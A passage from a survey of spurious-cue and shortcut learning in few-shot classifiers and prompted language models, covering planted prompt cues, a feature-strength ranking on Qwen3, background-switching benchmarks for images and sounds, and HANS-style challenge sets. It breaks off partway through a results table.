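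| Conflict cases | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

The columns for the usual task leave out sentiment, because both models already followed it almost without exception.

Naming the intended feature in an instruction barely helped Davinci, but it helped Text-Davinci-002 about as much as conflict cases did. An instruction can therefore replace informative examples, as the Bayesian account suggests, but apparently only if the model has learned to use instructions as evidence. *Focus On This, Not That! Steering LLMs With Adaptive Feature Specification* (2024) proposes teaching models to do this by fine-tuning them with instructions about which features to focus on and which to ignore.

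The interventions worked less well for some features than the averages suggest. Label words that named the type of text raised the share of conflict cases in which Text-Davinci-002 followed that feature from 28.7% to 95.5%. But when the intended feature was word overlap, label words and instructions slightly lowered the score, and adding conflict cases raised it only from 39.2% to 51.9%.

This is far from what Bayes' rule would give. With 5% label noise, as in the earlier example, each conflict case multiplies the odds between two rules by 19, so eight would multiply them by about 17 billion, enough to overwhelm any reasonable prior. Either the model wasn't weighing its examples this way, or "all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise" was hardly among the rules available to it. The researchers suggest that prompting may work partly by helping a model recognise a task it has already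 learned, and less by teaching it a relation between inputs and labels. That would explain why it was so much easier to get the model to use a familiar category than word overlap.

It also means that these interventions can't reliably make a few-shot task work when it depends on a feature the model tends not to use. If a user wants to sort sentence pairs by word overlap, 16 examples and a clear instruction might not be enough, as they weren't for this model.

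### A ranking of features

Those GPT-3 models date from 2020 and 2022. In 2026, researchers ran a similar test of competing features on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and published an informal write-up. They trained classifiers instead of writing prompts, and used 37 features, from language and sentence length to false claims and flattery.

In each contest, the two classes of training passages differed in two features, so either feature could separate them. In one contest, the first class consisted of Spanish passages with computer code and the second of English passages without code. The researchers then tested the classifier on Spanish passages without code and English passages with code, and it sorted them by language. They also ran the reverse contest, training on Spanish passages without code and English passages with code. They could build 663 such pairs from the 37 features,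 and running each pair in both directions made 1,326 contests.

In every contest they compared fine-tuning with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from the model's internal activations and leaves the model unchanged. For each classifier they computed a margin, which is the logarithm of the odds it gave in favour of one feature over the other, averaged over the two kinds of conflict case. They then looked for one number per feature, its strength, such that

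margin of feature A over feature B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting the result of a game. If language had a strength of 9 and code a strength of 4, for instance, the difference of 5 would predict odds of about 148 to 1 in favour of sorting by language.

The researchers tested whether the features could be ranked on a single scale of strength, which would not work if, for example, language beat code, code beat tone, and tone beat language. They left out one pair of features at a time, calculated the strengths from the remaining pairs, and predicted which feature in the left-out pair would win. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

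For probes, a short calculation shows why this works. Suppose that one feature shifts the model's average activation by a vector **a** in one direction or the other, and the second feature shifts it by **b**. In training the two always go together, so the probe learns to separate the classes along **a** + **b**. A conflict case has the first shift and the reverse of the second, **a** − **b**. Its position along the probe's direction is

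(**a** − **b**) · (**a** + **b**) = |**a**|² − |**b**|²

The probe therefore follows whichever feature moves the activations further, and the margin is the difference between two numbers, one for each feature. Each number measures a feature's availability, in the sense of Hermann and colleagues. This measure works less well for fine-tuning, where some planted strings had a far stronger influence than their effect on the activations would suggest.

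The strongest features included language and "leetspeak" (replacing letters with digits). Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (here, going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. Exaggeration helped only a little. One test passage attributed the tides to clockwork engines under the Atlantic, but the classifier still sorted it by its unemotional tone. A classifier trained to catch lies may therefore learn style instead if the lies in its training examples also differ from the honest answers in style. In a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuning made the harmful-advice feature considerably stronger and the other three safety-related features somewhat stronger.

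The researchers also named the intended feature in the classification prompt. Fine-tuned classifiers then relied more on that feature in the large majority of cases, including most of those in which they had favoured the competing feature. The instruction changed the answer that the model learned to give, but probes hardly changed, because a probe learns only from the model's representation of the passage and the instruction barely altered that representation.

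Counterexamples helped both kinds of classifier, and their effect depended on their number rather than their share of the data. This is discouraging for few-shot learning, where there can only be a few counterexamples. In another test, the researchers added one class of conflict cases to the training data, such as English passages with code, and labelled them by the weaker feature. The classifier then also got the opposite conflict cases right in 69% of contests. It usually failed when the difference in strength between the features was large.

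A ranking of features doesn't always predict which one a model will use. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every input the same answer. The direction of the correlation between features sometimes mattered too. A model trained on confident, happy passages against hesitant, sad ones learned to classify by mood, but one trained on confident, sad passages against hesitant, happy ones learned to classify by confidence.

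The write-up doesn't report how many passages each classifier trained on, so these results may not hold for 16 examples. A smaller test with examples in the prompt gave a ranking fairly similar to the fine-tuning one, with a rank correlation of 0.63 over 32 pairs. But its margins were about six times smaller, and a model of this size could barely classify from examples in a prompt.

The researchers report that AI systems carried out most of the experiments and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. The lead researcher thinks at least one of the conclusions is probably wrong, and gives the overall story an 80% chance of being right. The probe rankings were almost identical in four other models, so the existence of a ranking seems more certain than any feature's exact place in it.

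### Examples that rule out the rival rule

Planting a cue makes the examples less informative about which rule is intended. An experimenter can instead choose examples that distinguish between the possible rules. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* illustrates the difference with capitals and largest cities. "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" fits both "give the capital" and "give the largest city", so it doesn't determine the answer for the USA. "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" rules out "give the capital".

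The researchers tested this on two much larger Qwen3 models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to name the sport associated with a country. They made two pools of ten examples. In the first, the sport strongly suggested a single rule, while in the second, several rules could explain it. Both pools were tested with the same questions.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | 30 billion, ambiguous | 30 billion, identifying | 235 billion, ambiguous | 235 billion, identifying |
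|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2% | 17.6% | 26.5% | 42.1% |
| 4 | 15.1% | 41.0% | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| 8 | 16.4% | 55.9% | 20.2% | 60.2% |

Adding more identifying examples helped both models considerably. Adding more ambiguous examples, on which the rules agree, barely helped the smaller model and didn't help the larger one at all, as the theory predicts.

The second task was to name a person associated with a company, such as its founder. Identifying examples were better here too, by 17 to 23 points. But the advantage didn't grow with the number of examples, and the larger model got worse as the number rose from two to eight, whichever pool the examples came from. The two pools also contained different countries and companies, so they may have differed in more than ambiguity. An example with a famous national sport may be a better hint about what kind of answer the question calls for.

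A controlled version of the experiment removes this doubt. The researchers trained small networks to work out from examples whether the hidden task was addition, subtraction or multiplication, with results taken modulo 17 (the remainder after division by 17). The example (0, 0) → 0 fits all three operations, while most other pairs of numbers give three different results. By mixing the two kinds of example, the researchers could set how much information the examples carried. When every example was informative, the networks' error in identifying the task fell from 50% with one example to 6% with eight. When only a quarter were informative, the error fell from 66% to 45% over the same range, and it took 64 examples to reach 5%.

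These small networks are much simpler than a language model, but the results suggest that someone with room for eight demonstrations gains more from checking which wrong rules would also fit them than from adding eight more of the same kind.

### Training a learner to ignore the cue

Choosing better examples requires knowing the rival rule. Harutyunyan and colleagues instead tried to train networks that ignore spurious cues on their own. The networks received up to 512 labelled examples followed by a query. Most tasks used images that a separate pretrained network had converted into lists of numbers. One task was natural language inference, where negation words such as "never" were the spurious cue for contradiction.

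Ordinary training draws the examples and the query from the same source, so the cue also predicts the query's label and training does not discourage the network from using it. The researchers instead chose queries for which the cue did not predict the label. In the examples the cue still matched the label about nine times in ten, but a network that relied on it would make mistakes on the queries and be corrected for them. To stop the network from memorising the task, they also shuffled the order of the input numbers differently for each series.

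This worked well on the task used for training. On both the language task and images, the resulting learner did better on its worst group of items than standard methods did, including one designed for the purpose.

The network had learned to classify waterbirds and landbirds without relying on the background. The researchers then planted a stronger cue by adding a constant signal to the numbers for each image, positive for one background and negative for the other. The network got all of the agreement cases right and none of the conflict cases. It had learned to ignore the background as it appeared in its training images, but had not learned a general habit of looking for the intended feature.

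A network trained on many artificial tasks with different cues did better. It still worked on unfamiliar bird photographs, and when the planted signal was up to about 40% of the average strength of the image data. At full strength it failed completely, while the standard methods still gave meaningful results with 32 or more examples. These networks had only 80 million parameters and were trained only on such tasks, so it's an open question whether broad pretraining would make a language model more generally resistant to such cues.

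### How much a planted cue reveals about ordinary prompts

Planting a cue is the most direct way to show that it causes a model's answers. But the size of the effect isn't enough to tell how much harm such cues do in ordinary use, because that also depends on how many prompts contain a cue and how often it conflicts with the intended feature.

Suppose a cue lowers performance on conflict cases by 30 points, roughly the drop the planted sentence caused in the OPT models. If 5% of prompts contain such a cue and one query in ten is a conflict case, the average loss over all prompts is 0.05 × 0.1 × 30, or 0.15 points. If a company uses one prompt for everything, that prompt contains the cue, and half of the queries are conflict cases, the loss is 15 points. Only the 30-point figure comes from the planting experiments, which used models from 2022. The experiments on Qwen3 used different designs,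 so they don't update that figure.

A planted cue may also be easier to pick up than a natural one. It is often an exact string in a fixed position that predicts the answer in every example, while cues that come from a person's writing habits are more varied and less consistent. But experimenters usually plant one cue at a time, and real examples can contain several that point to the same answer. Researchers need to start from real data to find out which cues people put into their prompts and how often these mislead a model.

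## Experiments that switch the background in images and sounds

The background in a photograph or sound recording often provides a possible cue, even when nobody planted one. If every dog in a support set stands in snow, a system could learn to recognise either dogs or snow. Researchers can find out which by keeping the object or sound and changing the background.

### Episodes and prototypes

Researchers test few-shot classifiers on many small tasks called episodes, each with its own support set and query set. An "N-way K-shot" episode has N new classes with K support examples each, so a 5-way 5-shot episode with ten queries per class has 25 support examples and 50 queries. A classifier's score is its average accuracy over hundreds or thousands of episodes.

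Prototypical Networks, or ProtoNet for short, which give each query the label of the nearest prototype, are the easiest system to follow through an episode. The part of the network that turns an example into a point is the encoder, and the point is the example's embedding. With K support points **z**, the prototype of class *j* is

**p**ⱼ = (**z**₁ + **z**₂ + … + **z**_K) ÷ K

For a query at point **q**, the classifier measures the distance *d* to every prototype and converts the distances into probabilities:

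probability of class *j* = exp(−*d*(**q**, **p**ⱼ)) ÷ the sum of exp(−*d*(**q**, **p**ₗ)) over all classes *l*

The distance includes every difference between the points, whether it comes from the object or the background.

Suppose an encoder produces two numbers, one for the animal and one for the background. A dog on snow is at (2, 3) and a cat on grass is at (−2, −3). With one support photograph per class, these points are the prototypes. A dog on grass is at (2, −3), which is 6 units from the dog prototype and 4 from the cat prototype, so the classifier classifies it as a cat with a probability of 88%. It makes this mistake whenever the two support photographs differ more in the background number than in the animal number.

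More photographs help only if their backgrounds vary. Five dogs on snow and five cats on grass give the same prototypes as one of each. If one of the five photographs of each animal has the other background, the prototypes move to (2, 1.8) and (−2, −1.8). The classifier still gets the dog on grass wrong, but it gets it right if two of the five have the other background.

### Removing the background from photographs

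Luo, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning*, hand-cropped each photograph in part of miniImageNet to a rectangle around the object. They trained ProtoNet and one other system on the full photographs and on the crops, then tested each version on both.

Removing the background from the test photographs improved accuracy considerably in every comparison. On cropped test photographs, systems trained on crops did much better than systems trained on full photographs, apparently because systems that could use the backgrounds during training learned less about the objects. On full test photographs, the systems trained on full photographs did slightly better. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the lack of complex scenes in the cropped training data.

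In ordinary image classification, by contrast, earlier work found that backgrounds improve accuracy. Training and testing use the same classes, so a system that has learned that birds sit on branches can use this to recognise birds in new photographs. In a few-shot episode, the classes are new and the old associations no longer help, but the encoder still represents backgrounds because they were useful in training.

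Cropping also makes the object larger in the picture, which could raise accuracy by itself. And a photograph without a background can't show what a system does when the background is typical of the wrong class.

*MetaCoCo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) leaves the background of each photograph unchanged and varies which backgrounds a system encounters. It has 175,637 photographs of 100 classes, sorted by 155 contexts such as "autumn", "snow" and "rock". A system can train on some classes and contexts and then be tested on new classes in other contexts. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that existing methods did significantly worse under these conditions. But unfamiliar contexts can also make photographs harder to classify for a system that doesn't use the context as a cue.

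To measure how strong the spurious correlations are, Zhang and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Their photographs matched the name of the class with an average score of 0.142, compared with 0.164 to 0.266 in 17 other collections, and matched the name of the context slightly better. This shows that the surroundings are prominent in these photographs, but not that they predict the class, since a background can fill most of a picture and still occur equally often with every class.

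### Switching the background of a sound

Sounds allow a more controlled experiment because a researcher can mix any two recordings. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) mixes clips from five public collections. Each mixture has a foreground sound, which determines its class, and a background sound. Each of the 38 classes has four backgrounds. Coughing, for example, is mixed with wind, a vacuum cleaner, a thunderstorm or dripping water.

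Each mixture lasts five seconds, and the background is 8 decibels quieter than the foreground, so its amplitude is roughly 40% of the foreground's. Studies of noisy everyday settings have found average differences of 7 to 8 decibels. Two annotators checked the mixtures for problems such as an inaudible background or an unintended third sound, and kept 16,378 of 50,116.

Eight classes are only for testing: pig, crow, coughing, sneezing, chainsaw, blender, phone and crackling fire. In matched episodes, the support and query clips of a class have the same set of backgrounds. In switched episodes, the pairing changes, so a query may have a background that the support set paired with another class. The foreground classes are the same in both, and the measure of reliance on the background is

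gap = accuracy in matched episodes − accuracy in switched episodes

The table shows 5-way 5-shot accuracy for five methods with two encoders. CLAP is a large pretrained audio model, and ResNet12 is a much smaller network that the researchers trained on the other SpurAudio classes.

| Method | CLAP, matched | CLAP, switched | CLAP, gap | ResNet12, matched | ResNet12, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
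| ProtoNet | 95.30% | 86.98% | 8.32 | 79.34% | 68.89% |
| Baseline++ | 95.32% | 86.61% | 8.71 | 76.18% | 64.97% |
| DN4 | 94.96% | 85.91% | 9.05 | 84.14% | 78.42% |
| Proto-LP | 97.43% | 95.68% | 1.75 | 60.84% | 57.69% |
| Hela-VFA | 94.83% | 81.18% | 13.65 | 64.26% | 55.57% |

With CLAP, all five methods perform about equally well in matched episodes, but in switched episodes their accuracy ranges from 81% to 96%. ProtoNet's error rate nearly triples, from 4.7% to 13.0%. A larger encoder doesn't solve the problem. With Qwen2-Audio, which has 7 billion parameters, the gap between ProtoNet's matched and switched accuracy was 9.73 points.

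The gap also grew with louder backgrounds. In a harder version of the test, the researchers rearranged the backgrounds so that all eight test classes shared some of them, including rain and car horns. Accuracy fell further for every method they tried.

Accuracy in switched episodes could also be lower because some mixtures were harder to hear. The researchers therefore also tested queries with no background, while keeping the backgrounds in the support set. Accuracy on these clean queries was higher than in switched episodes but lower than in matched ones. If backgrounds were only noise, accuracy should have been highest on the clean queries, so a familiar background seems to help and a conflicting one to hurt. The comparison isn't perfect, because the lack of a background also makes clean queries differ from the support clips.

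There are only 56 ways to choose five of the eight test classes, so the 1,000 test episodes repeat the same combinations many times. The results are precise for these sounds but may not hold for others. The large encoders were also pretrained on recordings of these kinds of sounds, so the support clips may have partly brought out categories that the encoders already represented.

### One example or five

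In Abu Ayoub and colleagues' tests of Conv64, a small four-layer network, three methods had no measurable gap between matched and switched episodes with one example per class. This contradicts their conclusion that every method has a gap, whatever the number of examples. MAML, which readjusts the whole network for each episode, scored 52.14% in matched episodes and 53.73% in switched ones. LaplacianShot and PADDLE scored 0.38 and 0.09 points higher in switched episodes. These differences are within the variation between runs, so they aren't evidence that switching helped. With five examples per class, every method they tested on this network had a gap.

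With Conv64, the gap between ProtoNet's accuracy in matched and switched episodes grew from 2.30 points with one example to 10.77 with five. The four additional examples raised its accuracy by 19.8 points in matched episodes but only 11.3 in switched ones. Averaging several clips cancels out what differs between them, such as the pitch of a particular cough, and keeps what they share, including any shared background. Abu Ayoub and colleagues similarly suggest that additional examples can reinforce reliance on backgrounds.

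The way the episodes are built may also contribute. Each class has four backgrounds, and a single support clip contains only one of them. If the backgrounds are drawn at random, a matched query has a 25% chance of sharing its background with at least one support clip of its class when there is one clip, and a 76% chance when there are five. A small gap with one example may therefore mean that the shortcut was rarely available, not that the classifier would have ignored it.

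The gap doesn't always grow. For BPA, a method that compares all the clips in an episode with one another, the gap with ResNet12 fell from 7.06 to 5.40 points. In tests of three methods with up to ten examples, the gap levelled off.

### Length and direction

Abu Ayoub and colleagues explain the gap through the geometry of the embeddings, which are vectors with a length and a direction. In ProtoNet's version of Conv64, the average length fell from 83.3 for clean sounds to 58.7 for mixtures, but the direction hardly changed. The cosine similarity to the average clean sound of the class, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.938 for clean sounds and 0.928 for mixtures. The researchers found the same pattern in all 15 versions of the network they measured.

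Ordinary distance depends on both length and direction. If θ is the angle between the query and the prototype, then

|**q** − **p**|² = |**q**|² + |**p**|² − 2|**q**||**p**| cos θ

Two vectors with lengths of 83.3 and 58.7 are 24.6 apart even if they point in the same direction. ProtoNet counts this distance as a difference between the sounds, whereas a method that compares only the cosine of the angle between the vectors ignores it. The researchers therefore recommend methods that ignore length.

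Their results support this only in part. With Conv64, a standard classifier that depends on length had a gap of 12.65 points, while Baseline++, which uses cosine similarity, had a gap of 5.97. But the standard classifier was more accurate in switched episodes (63.14% vs. 59.23%). With ResNet12 and CLAP, Baseline++ had a slightly larger gap than ProtoNet. The researchers acknowledge that backgrounds also affect direction in deeper networks, yet their summary lists cosine similarity among the techniques that reduce the gap tenfold in large models.

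Another problem is that the measurement compares clean sounds with mixtures, while matched and switched episodes both consist of mixtures. Shortening can explain the gap between matched and switched episodes only if different backgrounds shorten the vectors by different amounts. The small change in direction might also matter if the vectors for sounds from different classes already point in similar directions.

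### Conflict cases from existing photographs

Changing a photograph's background takes more editing than mixing two sounds. In *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024) looked for suitable photographs in existing collections instead of editing them. FewSTAB, their procedure, first uses a vision-language model to caption every test photograph. A program then extracts the captions' nouns and adjectives, such as "table" and "green", as attributes. An attribute counts as spurious for a class if some photographs of that class have it and others don't.

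For each episode, the program draws five classes and chooses one spurious attribute for each, such as blue for vases and green for bowls. All support vases are then blue but not green, and all support bowls are green but not blue. The query vases are not blue, and where possible they have another class's attribute, such as green. Among the photographs that meet these conditions, the program selects those with the fewest other common attributes, so that a classifier can't easily use a different cue.

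Zheng and colleagues score each episode by the classifier's accuracy on its worst class, and average these scores over 3,000 episodes. If the accuracies for five classes are 90%, 85%, 80%, 70% and 25%, the episode scores 25%, whereas the average of 70% would hide the failure on the last class. Even in ordinary episodes, the worst of five accuracies is below their average unless all five are equal, so the researchers compare conflict episodes with random ones.

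They tested ten methods on miniImageNet, the larger tieredImageNet, and CUB-200, a collection of bird species. All ten did worse in conflict episodes on all three. The 5-shot results show how large the drop was:

| | miniImageNet | tieredImageNet | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet, worst class in random episodes | 51.95% | 62.53% | 75.68% |
| ProtoNet, worst class in conflict episodes | 32.07% | 30.95% | 60.06% |
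| Average drop for the ten methods | 15.05 | 26.12 | 14.72 |
| Average drop with random support photographs | 6.67 | 15.75 | 7.94 |

For the last row, the researchers selected the queries in the same way but drew each class's support photographs at random. Accuracy still fell, although they no longer deliberately tied an attribute to each class. Some of this drop may be due to harder photographs, since a vase in unusual surroundings could be difficult for any classifier. Random support photographs can also share an attribute by chance. The planted correlation accounts for the remaining 7 to 10 points of the full drop, which is a more cautious estimate of the shortcut's effect.

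On miniImageNet, reversing a cue lowered the worst-class score more than removing it did. The score fell by 5.13 points when queries lacked the attribute of their own class, and by 13.30 points when they also had the attribute of another class. Selecting photographs with few other attributes increased the second drop to 15.05 points.

Zheng and colleagues present FewSTAB as a new way to compare methods, but worst-class scores ranked the methods similarly in random and conflict episodes, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 1.00. Average accuracy is less informative. In the 5-shot tests on tieredImageNet, the five most accurate methods had average accuracies of 82.9% to 84.9% but worst-class scores of 30% to 31% in conflict episodes. On miniImageNet, the method BOIL had an average accuracy of 72.8% but a worst-class score of 13.1%.

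The captions are a weak point of the procedure. On miniImageNet, two captioning models agreed on only about a third of the attributes. The ten methods ranked nearly the same with either model, which the researchers take as evidence that caption errors matter little. But this evidence is limited, because random episodes, which don't use captions, produce almost the same ranking.

### What the remedies cost

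As with planted cues, a small gap means little if a method is inaccurate in both kinds of episode. Proto-LP, which finds groups among all the unlabelled queries in an episode and spreads the labels through them, was the most accurate of the five methods in both kinds when used with CLAP. With ResNet12 it also had a small gap, but its accuracy in switched episodes was 11 points lower than ProtoNet's. With Wav2Vec 2.0, a model pretrained on speech, its gap was 11.14 points.

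Abu Ayoub and colleagues explain that Proto-LP needs an encoder that already places sounds of the same class close together. It also needs a batch of queries, so it doesn't suit a device that has to classify each sound as it arrives. Each test episode contains exactly ten queries per class, which probably makes the groups easier to find than in a real stream of sounds.

DN4 compares many small parts of each input instead of averaging them into a single vector, which could let it match the foreground and ignore the rest. With ResNet12, it was the most accurate of the five methods in both kinds of episode. But this advantage may not carry over to other settings. With CLAP, DN4's gap was larger than ProtoNet's, and in FewSTAB's 5-shot conflict episodes on tieredImageNet, its worst-class score was 16.07%, compared with 30.95% for ProtoNet.

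MAML adjusts its encoder for each episode, which may reduce its dependence on the background. On Conv64 with five examples, MAML scored 69.11% in matched episodes and 64.87% in switched ones, while ProtoNet scored 71.94% and 61.17%. If these averages held for a mix of matched and switched queries, MAML would be more accurate once more than about 43% of the queries had switched backgrounds. However, BOIL also adjusts its encoder for each episode and was among the worst methods in FewSTAB, so adaptation doesn't reliably protect against misleading backgrounds.

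The most direct way to deal with the background in photographs is to crop to the object. Luo and colleagues found that training only on crops slightly reduced accuracy on full photographs, but systems trained on crops half the time and full photographs the other half did relatively well on both. Sounds that overlap in time and frequency can't be cropped this way, because cutting out the background would also remove some of the foreground.

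Cropping by hand is impractical for large collections, so Luo and colleagues developed COSOC, which finds the objects automatically. It takes random crops from the training photographs of a class, groups similar ones, and treats content that recurs in many photographs as the object. At test time, it looks for content that the support photographs of a class share. They report that this improved accuracy. But if all five dogs stand in snow, the photographs share the snow too, so the method may fail in the episodes where the background is the best shortcut.

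Methods designed to counter spurious correlations have had modest results. Zheng and colleagues tested interventional few-shot learning, which tries to correct for misleading knowledge from earlier training. When added to four existing methods, it improved the worst-class score in five of eight comparisons. The changes ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 3.2.

Zheng and colleagues left out classifiers built on large vision-language models such as CLIP, because they are trained and make predictions in a completely different way. These classifiers can use a class's name as well as its example photographs. The word "dog" might help show whether the animal or the snow matters, much as an instruction can in a prompt, but the FewSTAB experiments didn't test this.

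## Test sets built against known cues, and searches for unknown ones

Text researchers often know of a cue in a dataset before they test a model on it, so they can write conflict cases for that cue and collect them in a challenge set. Testing on this set shows whether a learner picks up cues that occur in real training data, but it covers only the cues that someone thought to test.

### HANS

HANS is the best-known challenge set for natural language inference. McCoy and colleagues built it around three faulty rules, all of which predict "entailment" when the hypothesis reuses the premise's words.

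| Rule: predict entailment if the hypothesis is ... | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise (lexical overlap) | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

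The rules work well on MNLI, the large inference dataset used to train the models. In its training set, 2,158 pairs fit the lexical overlap rule and 261 contradict it. For the constituent rule, the counts are 1,004 and 58. Even the 261 contradicting pairs are weak evidence against the overlap rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A learner could keep the overlap rule and handle those 133 pairs with a second shortcut based on negation.

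HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. Half the pairs are agreement cases and half are conflict cases. McCoy and colleagues chose the vocabulary so that every sentence is plausible, and used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. They used two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because it was often unclear whether a pair was a contradiction or neutral. If a model answers "contradiction" or "neutral", the answer is counted as "non-entailment".

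Four models trained on all of MNLI got almost all the agreement cases right but usually less than 10% of the conflict cases. BERT, the most advanced of the four, got every case wrong when the subject and object had swapped places. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the problem.

### What more examples do to a few-shot learner

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, tested whether few-shot fine-tuning avoids this shortcut. They used RoBERTa-large with the fill-in format of Gao and colleagues, which lets the model answer before any fine-tuning, so they could measure what the examples changed. They fine-tuned the model on 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 examples per label, drew five random samples of each size, and reported the median.

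They repeated the experiment on two other datasets. SNLI is another inference dataset, and its challenge set, the Scramble Test, has pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and the same sentence with the two people swapped. The other dataset is for recognising duplicate questions from the website Quora, and its challenge set, PAWS, has pairs of questions that share nearly all their words. The scores are accuracies except in the last two columns, which give F1, a measure that combines the share of duplicates the model finds with the share of its finds that are correct.

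| | MNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scramble | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 51.1 | 62.6 | 49.7 | 64.7 | 35.4 | 51.8 |
| 512 examples per label | 84.3 | 54.8 | 88.1 | 50.1 | 82.1 | 29.6 |
| The same, with a penalty on changing weights | 82.7 | 60.2 | 87.6 | 55.4 | 81.5 | 37.1 |
| The same, with 18 of 24 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 | 78.6 | 35.6 |
| Standard fine-tuning with a new classifier | 81.4 | 52.6 | 86.5 | 49.8 | 80.9 | 26.8 |

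Fine-tuning raised every ordinary score and lowered every challenge score. The HANS score averages agreement and conflict cases, so it understates the effect. For lexical overlap, median accuracy on conflict cases fell below 10%, while accuracy on agreement cases reached 100%.

The 62.6% before fine-tuning may slightly overstate the model's ability. Utama and colleagues calculated the probability of "non-entailment" by adding the probabilities of "neutral" and "contradiction". A model that gives entailment 40% and each of the others 30% therefore counts as answering "non-entailment", which is correct in all conflict cases. But half of the HANS pairs are entailments, so a model that only leaned towards one label would score 50%. The model must have had some ability to tell the cases apart before fine-tuning.

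The fine-tuned model answered "entailment" mostly when the words overlapped. It couldn't have scored 84.3% on MNLI by favouring that answer regardless of overlap. Odd wording can't account for the decline, because the researchers tested the model on the same sentences before and after fine-tuning.

Utama and colleagues fine-tuned on 32 examples per label for 10 to 50 passes through the data. Accuracy on conflict cases dropped immediately, then changed little with more training. The pattern was the same with three other prompt wordings and with three smaller models.

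A likely reason is that the samples contained almost no conflict cases for the word overlap cue. Such cases make up less than 0.1% of MNLI, so a sample of 16 examples for each of the three labels would contain fewer than 0.05 of them on average, and a sample of 512 per label fewer than two. This matches the Bayesian account's prediction for agreement cases.

### Keeping the weights close to where they started

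Utama and colleagues treat the decline as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys something a network could do before. Their remedy penalises the model for moving its weights away from their pretrained values:

total loss = α × ordinary loss + (1 − α) × (λ ÷ 2) × Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, θᵢ* is its pretrained value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, at 5,000 in these experiments. The balance α changes during training. At step *t*,

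α = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.01 × (*t* − *t*₀)))

where *t*₀ is the point at which 60% of the training steps are complete. Three hundred steps before that point α is about 0.05, so the penalty dominates. Three hundred steps after it α is about 0.95, and the model mostly fits the examples.

The penalty lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.6 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but the model kept 5.4 of the 7.8 points it would otherwise have lost on HANS. The penalty also raised scores on the other two challenge sets, though they remained well below their starting values. Freezing the lower 18 layers gave a slightly better HANS result, but it lowered MNLI accuracy by 7.8 points and made the Scramble result worse.

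This method doesn't require anyone to name the cue in advance. On HANS, it helped most with around 32 examples per label, which is within the usual few-shot range. But it can only preserve tendencies the pretrained model already has. If a model tends to use the cue from the start, keeping its weights in place would presumably preserve that too.

### The shortcut with 48 examples

Most people wouldn't call training on 512 examples per label few-shot learning. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) fine-tuned the same model in much the same way on 16 examples per label, or 48 in total. After training on MNLI examples, the model got 98.7% of the HANS agreement cases right and 7.4% of the conflict cases. With SNLI examples, the figures were 91.3% and 31.7%.

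The average of the first two figures is 53%, lower than the 54.8% that Utama and colleagues measured with 32 times as many examples. Utama and colleagues had found a gradual decline, so the two experiments differ on how quickly the model comes to rely on the shortcut. Kavumba and colleagues averaged three runs and took their prompt and training settings from the best results of Gao and colleagues, and such choices may matter a lot with so few examples. In both experiments, the model follows word overlap much more than its ordinary accuracy would suggest.

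Training on far more data can reverse this. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on all of MNLI. The model got 81.4% of the lexical overlap conflict cases right after one pass through the data and 92.4% after six. The extra passes probably helped because the full dataset contains a few hundred conflict cases to learn from, whereas a sample of 48 is unlikely to contain any. Bandel and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on overlap, and they suggest that larger models are better at learning from rare kinds of example.

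They measured reliance on the cue by subtracting accuracy on conflict cases from accuracy on agreement cases, but this difference can shrink even when overall accuracy barely improves. For the base version of BERT, one of their smaller models, it shrank from 93.7 points after one pass to 18.5 after six. Accuracy on agreement cases fell from 97.3% to 62.0% while accuracy on conflict cases rose from 3.6% to 43.5%, so overall accuracy only went from 50.5% to 52.8%. The model stopped answering "entailment" to everything, but it hardly learned to tell the two kinds of case apart. RoBERTa-large clearly did learn to, with 99.6% accuracy on agreement cases and 92.4% on conflict cases.

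Even RoBERTa-large had not overcome its reliance on word overlap in general. After six epochs of training on the Quora questions, it classified only 23.9% of the PAWS conflict cases correctly.

### Challenge sets for prompted language models

Demonstrations can change which feature a prompted model follows, even though they don't change its weights. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight language models on their Shortcut Suite, which has six kinds of cue. Three come from HANS. For the other three, the researchers altered ordinary MNLI pairs by adding a phrase with a negation to the hypothesis, adding repetitive filler to the premise, or rewriting the premise in the style of the Bible.

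They tested each model without demonstrations and with three randomly chosen MNLI examples. The table gives some of the scores for lexical overlap, first without demonstrations and then with three.

| Model | Ordinary MNLI pairs | Agreement cases | Conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% → 83.9% | 96.7% → 96.7% | 100.0% → 99.3% |
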